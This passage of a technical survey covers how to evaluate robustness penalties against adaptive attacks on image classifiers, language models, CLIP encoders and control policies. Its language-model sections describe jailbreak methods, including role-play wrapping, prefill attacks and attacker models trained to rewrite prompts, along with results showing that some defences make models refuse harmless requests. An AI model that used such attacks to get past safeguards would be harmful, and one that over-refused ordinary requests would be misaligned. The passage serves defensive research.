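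Researchers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed for one specific defence. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included such a test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, most of which added no robustness. The original papers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field.

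Few of these defences were penalties, but penalties have failed in the same way. Chan and colleagues reported 15.5% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with a regularisation term on its Jacobian. Croce and Hein retrained it and measured 0.26%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken. It still considers adversarial training robust in practice, but says the method scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models.

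### The tests in order

The developer needs a baseline network with the same data, architecture and training length but no penalty, and should run every test on both networks:

1. Run PGD for at least 100 steps from several random starting points, and count an image as lost if any run succeeds. Repeat with other step sizes, such as ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε.
2. Replace cross-entropy with a margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.
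3. Run AutoAttack on the full test set.
4. Run a gradient-free attack for longer than AutoAttack does.
5. Compute adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the penalised one.
6. Design an attack around the penalty.

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, so 1,000 steps may find few adversarial examples that 50 steps would miss.

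Attacking with a margin loss, as Robey and colleagues also do in BETA, can change which method looks better. In experiments by Wang and colleagues (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with MART on CIFAR-10 had 52.83% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 51.88% for TRADES. Under the C&W attack, which uses a margin loss, TRADES led with 49.33% to MART's 48.66%. Under AutoAttack, TRADES also led, with 47.62% to 46.70%.

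A longer gradient-free attack can also lower the measured accuracy. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so the network's output jumps when the image changes slightly. Its accuracy was 20.44% after one run of 5,000 queries with AutoAttack's gradient-free part. With ten runs of 10,000 queries, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

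### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein fixed all of AutoAttack's settings in advance, so nobody has to tune it for a new network.

**APGD on cross-entropy** adapts its step size during the attack, whereas PGD keeps it fixed. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This finds adversarial examples for networks on which ordinary PGD stalls or overshoots.

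**Targeted APGD** catches networks that hide behind extreme confidence. It uses a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which for an untargeted attack is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For an image of a cat with logits of 2, 1 and 0, DLR is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves DLR at −0.5 but changes the margin loss from −1 to −10. The attack runs once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

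**FAB** searches for the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary, and succeeds if that change fits within the perturbation budget. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it can work where the gradient of the loss has vanished.

**Square** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It never computes a gradient, so it works even on networks whose gradients are missing or misleading.

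Each part fails badly on some networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 0.031. The last network, by Pang and colleagues, was the product of a training loss meant to replace the usual cross-entropy:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
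| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian term, Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On the TRADES network, the four attacks give accuracies within about six points of each other. On the other networks, a developer who ran only one attack could misjudge accuracy by 40 to 90 points. Targeted APGD is the most dependable of the four. Across 49 networks, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points behind, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

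### Adapting the attack to the penalty

Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping an adaptive attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent, and adding complications only when the simple version fails. The attack should cover the whole defence, including any image preprocessing. Its loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a more successful attack. Robey and colleagues' ten-class example showed that cross-entropy does not meet this requirement.

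If the network contains a step with no derivative, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and substitute a similar smooth function in the backward pass. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

Suitable adaptations for each family follow from what its penalty controls:

| Penalty on | What training may have distorted | How to adapt the attack |
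|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | The slope at the clean image | Start near the edge of the budget and maximise logit differences |
| Curvature | The loss along the directions and distances used in training | Start in other directions and at other distances |
| Disagreement | The points that the training attack reaches | Attack each wrong class separately, with more steps and a margin loss |
| Lipschitz constant | The scale of the logits | Use a loss that ignores scale, and search inside the certified radius for errors in the certificate |

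Penalties added to adversarial training also need to be compared with adversarial training alone, because a comparison with an undefended network would not show whether the penalty had reduced robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

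Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attack is working:

- A single-step attack lowers accuracy more than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large ε becomes, even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the whole image.
- A much larger ε barely increases the attack's success.
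- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

The opposite of the first sign, lower accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, is normal. Only an extreme gap points to catastrophic overfitting.

SOAR and DeepDefense show the second sign, since Square lowered their accuracy more than PGD did. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran most of these checks on their gradient-penalised Swin-B and found none of the signs. For example, the model's accuracy fell smoothly to zero as ε grew.

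A network can show none of the five signs and still be much weaker than reported. The Jacobian network of Chan and colleagues withstood the Square attack far better than it withstood the gradient attacks, as expected of a network without these signs. Its reported accuracy was too high because the original evaluation used too weak an attack.

### A verdict on invented results

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, and the same network with a new penalty added. The budget is 8/255 unless the row gives another:

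| Test (invented figures) | PGD training | PGD training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| FGSM | 57.1% | 59.0% |
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | 52.0% | 60.5% |
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy, 10 restarts | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| PGD-100, margin loss | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| AutoAttack | 47.8% | 44.9% |
| Square, 50,000 queries | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Examples from a third network | 64.0% | 57.5% |
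| PGD-1000 at ε = 1 | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Attack adapted to the penalty | 47.7% | 41.3% |

An evaluation using only PGD-20 would show a gain of 8.5 points in adversarial accuracy. PGD-1000 with restarts would seem to confirm most of that gain.

The penalised column contains three warning signs. FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD-20 does, both black-box attacks lower it more than PGD-1000 does, and 13.7% of images are still classified correctly when the attacker may change them completely. Switching the attack from cross-entropy to the margin loss also lowers the penalised network's accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the baseline.

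The penalty masks gradients and makes the network less robust. The network's adversarial accuracy is 2.9 points below the baseline's under AutoAttack and 6.4 points below it under the adapted attack. The developer should report an adversarial accuracy of 41.3%, or the share of images the network classifies correctly under every attack if that is lower.

A convincing gain would appear under both AutoAttack and the adapted attack, in several training runs, with no loss of clean accuracy. It would also have to exceed the sampling noise. An accuracy near 48% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.5 points.

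### The penalty families under AutoAttack

The next table compares penalties on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the difference in adversarial accuracy from PGD training in the same experiment, which is fairer than comparing rows from different papers. An asterisk marks a figure that rests on a weaker or different attack than the full AutoAttack, and an empty cell means that no comparable figure is available:

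| Penalty on | Method | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Against PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGD training | ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 46.74% | baseline |
| None | PGD training | WRN-28-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | baseline |
| Input gradient | ℓ1 norm | PreActResNet-18 | 77.74% | 39.60% | −2.45 |
| Curvature | CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 33.70% | |
| Curvature | CURE | WRN-28-10 | 83.11% | 38.50% | |
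| Curvature | Local linearity | WRN-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% | about +3* |
| Curvature | GradAlign | ResNet-18 | 82.93% | 45.75% | −2.58 |
| Curvature | SOAR | ResNet-10 | 87.95% | 18.25%* | −20.74* |
| Disagreement | TRADES | ResNet-18 | 79.67% | 47.62% | +0.88 |
| Disagreement | TRADES | WRN-28-10 | 85.35% | 51.88% | +0.92 |
| Disagreement | MART | ResNet-18 | 77.93% | 46.70% | −0.04 |
| Disagreement | MART | WRN-28-10 | 82.78% | 50.89% | −0.07 |
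| Lipschitz constant | Layer norms | ResNet-18 | | | |

The figures for PGD training, TRADES and MART are averages of three runs by Wang and colleagues. Croce and Hein measured CURE and local linearity on networks that the methods' developers supplied or published. The Lipschitz row is empty because BRONet-L, the closest candidate, has a different architecture and its developers trained it against ℓ2 changes.

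TRADES is the only penalty that improves on PGD training under the full AutoAttack, and it does so by less than a point. It also loses 3.25 points of clean accuracy on ResNet-18 and 2.14 on the wider network, so part of the gain may come from trading clean accuracy for adversarial accuracy. MART loses nearly five points of clean accuracy on both networks, with no gain under AutoAttack.

The PGD-trained network in this experiment had eight points lower clean accuracy than the network trained with the gradient penalty, so the table makes the penalty look worse than it is. A developer who values clean accuracy might prefer the penalty.

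Local linearity has the largest gain, but that figure comes from its developers' own comparison on one architecture. AutoAttack did confirm the adversarial accuracy they reported for the penalised network. CURE has no AutoAttack baseline from the same experiment, but its adversarial accuracy is 12 to 13 points below that of Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained networks with the same nominal architectures. Small differences in training can't explain a gap that large.

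### RobustBench in 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 collection from the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, 24.3 points more than the PGD-trained WRN-28-10 in the table above. Other lists can lag behind; CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* has only three entries, the highest at 71.1%.

Changes to the loss function account for very little of the 24.3-point lead. In matched comparisons, TRADES scores 0.92 points higher than PGD training, and the improved KL loss scores 0.42 points higher than TRADES. If these gains are additive, they account for 1.3 points, roughly a twentieth of the lead.

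Additional data and larger networks explain much more, as the earlier comparison of TRADES networks showed. The best of those networks, a WRN-70-16, reaches 70.69%, which is 4.6 points below the leader, and that gap remains unexplained. All three networks on CodeSOTA's list also use the WRN-70-16 architecture.

Extra data also helps small networks. An older copy of the leaderboard in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* lists a PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images at 58.63%, 11 points above the similar ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained with TRADES.

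### Criticism of AutoAttack as a standard

One objection is that a fixed attack can't test every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and acknowledge that its gradient-based parts can fail on discontinuous networks such as k-winners-take-all.

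Developers may also tune their defences to a fixed standard. To counter this, RobustBench's maintainers welcome adaptive evaluations from outside, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate, according to the project description reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. The leaderboard then records the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the PreActResNet-18 in Carlini's copy, that is 58.50%, from an additional targeted attack.

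The difference of 0.13 points is typical of networks without masked gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran an extended version of AutoAttack that took more than five times as long, and their network's accuracy fell by only 0.08 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, one network has a proven lower limit of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack overestimates its adversarial accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The main risk of overestimation is with unusual defences, and a new penalty may be one.

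*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021, last revised in 2024) questions the threat model. It argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all the attacked images, and that results on small CIFAR-10 images do not carry over to higher resolutions. The point about resolution is a good reason to test on ImageNet as well. The point about detection is weaker, because an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it too. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten proposed detection methods with adaptive attacks.

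## Penalties for language models, vision-language models and control policies

Image attacks shift every pixel by a small amount, but words are discrete, so text cannot be shifted this way. Penalties for language models therefore compare internal representations or output probabilities, and the threat model is a set of permitted edits rather than a radius ε. Vision-language encoders can still be attacked through pixels, but their output is a vector that many later tasks share. For control policies, which steer machines such as robots, the threat model still uses a radius ε, but the output is a long sequence of actions instead of one label.

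### Why text needs different penalties

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector, its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), methods from computer vision are hard to transfer to language models because tokens are discrete and because the models generate their output one token at a time.

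Attackers can edit characters, swap words for synonyms or rewrite whole sentences. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, collect published results for classifiers that flag harmful posts:

| Edits | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | ALBERT, hate speech | 91.8% | 13.1% |
| Words | XLNet, misinformation | 77.8% | 22.7% |
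| Several levels | LSTM, hate speech or spam | 99.1% | 32.7% |

The figures come from different studies, so they don't show which kind of edit is most harmful.

Virtual adversarial training, the KL penalty of Miyato and colleagues, has a version for text classifiers that perturbs embeddings:

1. Rescale the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. Otherwise training could enlarge them until a change of length ε no longer mattered.
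2. Search for the worst change r as for images, but with ε limiting its length across the whole text.
3. Add the same KL penalty, computed on the embeddings instead of the pixels.

Its purpose, as with images, is to improve accuracy when there are few labels, so success at that is weak evidence of robustness to typos or synonyms. A radius in embedding space is also a poor model of real edits. Replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet barely changes what a reader sees, but it can turn one familiar token into several rare ones with distant embeddings. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, so a radius that covers the synonyms of "good" may also cover "bad".

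An output-consistency penalty avoids this problem by comparing predictions on real texts. The developer edits a text x into x′ and penalises the KL divergence between the two predictions, as for images. Finding the worst x′ is hard because a sentence with ten words that each have five synonyms has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. The developer therefore has to search one word at a time or use edits prepared in advance.

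Chai and colleagues instead use a language model to rewrite each post in several ways. Several classifiers then classify every version, and a weighted average of their predictions determines the final classification. They also train the classifiers on adversarial examples but add no consistency penalty, so their results can't show how well such a penalty works against character or word edits.

### Matching outputs or activations in large language models

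A large language model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play or another misleading frame, a failure called a jailbreak. In a related failure, sycophancy, the model gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it. In both cases, the clean prompt corresponds to x and the wrapped prompt to x′.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two ways of training a model to treat both prompts alike. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on outputs:

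1. Collect prompts that the model refuses when they are clean but answers when they are wrapped. This gave 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.
2. Have the current model respond to each clean prompt.
3. Train the model with cross-entropy to give that response to the wrapped prompt.

This cross-entropy, averaged over possible responses, equals KL( p(clean) ‖ p(wrapped) ) plus a constant. BCT therefore penalises disagreement with the clean prediction, which is held fixed. Unlike TRADES, it doesn't search for the worst perturbation during training, because the wrapped prompts are prepared in advance.

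Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state. Its penalty is the average over layers l and tokens t of

‖ h_{t,l}(wrapped) − h⁰_{t,l}(clean) ‖²

where h holds the activations of the model in training and h⁰ those of the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, since matching at every position made the model behave erratically. Irpan and colleagues first checked the idea without any training, by copying clean activations into a small model while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

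The next table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on two test sets, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered on two others:

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
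| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stops far more jailbreaks, but it also makes Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The two harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts. All the prompts were chosen because they look dangerous, so the refusal rates overstate how often the model would refuse an ordinary user. Irpan and colleagues add that milder BCT settings reduced helpfulness less, and that their training left out the usual examples that teach a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

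Using both penalties on Gemini gave almost the same result as using BCT alone. The two penalties evidently change the model in different ways, because the distance between activations rose during BCT in a test on sycophancy.

Irpan and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks that included some types not seen in training, but they did not adapt any of the attacks to the trained models.

Neither penalty contains a label, which creates the same risk as in TRADES. A model that already complies with a harmful clean prompt would learn to comply with the wrapped one too. Step 1 therefore keeps only prompts that the model refuses.

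### Where activation penalties fail

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompts in two more places. One penalty measures the cosine distance between hidden units inside each layer. The other measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Against jailbreaks, the attention penalty gave the largest average improvement across five models, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

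The methods differ more clearly under prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that it continues in a compliant tone. BCT reduced the extra compliance from this attack to 0.0%, while the losses of the three activation-level methods had almost no effect on training. A likely reason is that the clean and attacked inputs are identical up to the inserted words. A model that processes text from left to right has the same activations on that shared part, so there is no difference to penalise.

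In long conversations where the user rejects every answer, some models produce text that resembles distress. BCT nearly eliminated such responses in Gemma 3 27B, but all three activation-level penalties made them more frequent than in the original model. A penalty that works against one kind of prompt change may therefore do harm under another. These results come from prepared prompts, not from an attacker trained against each defended model.

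### A KL term tested with an adapted attacker

BCT trains on responses that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead correct the responses that the model gives as it changes:

1. Give the model the wrapped prompt and let it write a response.
2. Give a frozen copy of the original model the clean prompt, and record the probability it assigns to each token of that response.
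3. For each token, compute δ = log(probability under the trained model) − log(probability under the frozen copy).
4. Update the weights to reduce the average δ.

If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.01, δ is 4.1. If both give it 0.6, δ is zero. The average of δ is KL( p(wrapped) ‖ p(clean) ), the reverse of the direction in BCT. It acts most strongly on outputs that the trained model currently produces and the frozen copy would not. The prompts still come from a fixed set.

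To test the result, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was a language model with 7 billion parameters that rewrote its prompts after seeing the defended model's replies, with up to 40 attempts per request. The table gives attack success under fixed and adapted attacks, along with accuracy on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions exactly). On-policy training is Han and colleagues' method.

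| Model and training | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
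| gpt-oss-20b, original | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper's summary figures for BCT disagree with one another, so the table uses its per-model results.

The fixed attacks hide a weakness that the adapted ones reveal. On Qwen3-4B, BCT looks perfect until the attacker can respond to it.

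No attack succeeds against the BCT version of gpt-oss-20b, but the model has also lost nearly all its ability in mathematics. BCT used ten times the learning rate of on-policy training on both Qwen models, and on gpt-oss-20b it made nine passes over the data where Irpan and colleagues made one. Some of the damage may therefore come from these settings rather than from the method.

On-policy training also has drawbacks, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 21.6 points on MATH-500 and 19.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training also takes more computation, because the model must generate up to eight new responses per prompt at each step.

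The adapted test covers 83 harmful requests per model, so even a result of 0.0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.4%. The training prompts and the attacker's examples were both role-play and invented scenarios. An attacker that takes a different approach or uses the defended model's gradients might succeed more often.

### Keeping image embeddings close to the original

CLIP-type models have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They can classify images without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, and the model predicts the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

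A developer could make the image encoder robust with ordinary adversarial training on labelled photographs, but this may distort the embeddings of everything outside those classes. FARE, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the original embeddings as the target instead. Its loss is

max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖₂²

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the frozen original. Each training step has three operations:

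1. Compute φ₀(x) for the clean image.
2. Use PGD to find the change δ that moves φ(x + δ) furthest from it.
3. Update φ to reduce that distance.

The method needs neither labels nor captions. It also limits how far clean embeddings drift, because the attacker can choose δ = 0.

A small distance between the original and perturbed image embeddings protects every zero-shot task to some extent. Suppose the original image embedding has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the caption for cat and 0.22 with the caption for dog. If the two caption embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, they are 0.447 apart. Moving the image embedding by a distance r reduces cat's lead of 0.06 by at most 0.447r, so the label can't change while r is below 0.134. This supports using the penalty but doesn't certify robustness, because PGD may miss the perturbation that moves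 the embedding furthest.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders at ε = 2/255 and 4/255. They found that these encoders kept more zero-shot accuracy on clean images than encoders trained with labels, and that larger vision-language models could use them without being retrained.

In an adapted test, the attacker should directly maximise a wrong caption's score relative to the correct caption's, rather than reuse the training objective. The change that moves the embedding furthest may not be the one that favours a wrong caption. The developer should also measure clean accuracy on datasets not used in fine-tuning.

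### Policies that act on perturbed observations

In reinforcement learning, a policy π takes an observation s, such as a robot's joint angles, and assigns a probability to each action. Training maximises the return, the sum of rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The attacker can change each number in the observation by up to ε at every step, but can't change the robot's actual position. One poor action may do little damage, but many in a row can make the robot fall.

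SA-Reg, a penalty from 2020, is the average over observations of

max over ‖s̃ − s‖_∞ ≤ ε of TV( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) )

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. TV is 0.3 in the earlier cat and dog example, where the probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. In practice, developers use the KL divergence because TV is never more than √(KL/2). In the example, the KL divergence is 0.226, so TV can be at most 0.34. Developers estimate the maximum by computing the range that each output of the policy can take, so they can train the policy without an attacker.

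Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that SA-Reg and two later penalties all belong to upper bounds on the same quantity, the return that an optimal attacker can take away. For SA-Reg, the bound is

lost return ≤ [ 2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² ] · average TV

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This corrects a small error in the constant of the original bound.

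The other two bounds use the advantage A(s, a), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action:

- For Radial, the bound is −1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the actions that the policy takes under attack, plus a multiple of the average TV.
- For WocaR-RL, it is −1/(1 − γ) times the average worst-case advantage of the actions that the policy takes without an attack, plus a multiple of the average TV. The worst-case advantage assumes that the attacker will interfere from then on.

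The TV term appears in both, although neither Radial nor WocaR-RL includes it in its penalty. Andam and colleagues think this is why adding a KL term improved both methods in earlier experiments.

The bounds are very loose, however. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant for SA-Reg is 20,000, so an average TV of 0.01 allows a loss of 200, the largest possible. The bounds are useful for choosing which terms to include in the penalty, but they guarantee little about a trained policy.

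### Learning the penalty weight

Instead of trying several fixed values of λ, Andam and colleagues treat it as a Lagrange multiplier. They set a limit on the lost return and let training adjust λ. The limit is a fraction η of the policy's current return, and after each batch of experience the update is

λ ← max( 0, λ + ν · (C − limit) )

where C is the estimated bound and ν a step size. With a return of 5,000 and η = 0.2, the limit is 1,000. If C is 1,500 and ν is 0.0001, λ rises by 0.05. If C is 800, λ falls by 0.02.

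Andam and colleagues call their approach Robustness as a Constraint (RaC). RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the bounds for SA-Reg and Radial. RaC-Mono is related to WocaR-RL and requires that the return under attack never fall from one update to the next. To make training work, they replace the largest possible reward and advantage with the largest ones observed, and leave out terms for how far the policy has moved since it collected its data. Training therefore aims to meet the limit but does not guarantee it.

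The experiments use three simulated robots. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers of three types, all trained against the particular policy, so the attacks were adapted to the defence. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging type:

| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
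| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial with KL term | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with KL term | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
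| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Adding the KL term raised the return under attack in all six comparisons, often by thousands of points. The learned weight helped less consistently. RaC-SA beat SA-Reg by a wide margin on two robots but did slightly worse on Hopper. RaC-Radial beat Radial with the KL term on two robots but did worse on HalfCheetah.

Two features of the experiment make the figures less certain. Andam and colleagues trained many policies per method and reported the one that did best under attack, which favours methods whose results vary widely. Returns also varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,335 for RaC-SA on Walker2d under the most damaging attack.

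Learning λ also doesn't remove the need for tuning, because the developer now has to choose the tolerance η. Under one type of attack, RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah had a return of 888 with η = 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. η is easier to interpret than λ, but the trained policy may lose more than η allows. On Hopper, RaC-Radial trained with a tolerance of 20% lost 43% of its return under attack. The tolerance applies to returns that discount later rewards, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a developer should still measure the loss with trained attackers.
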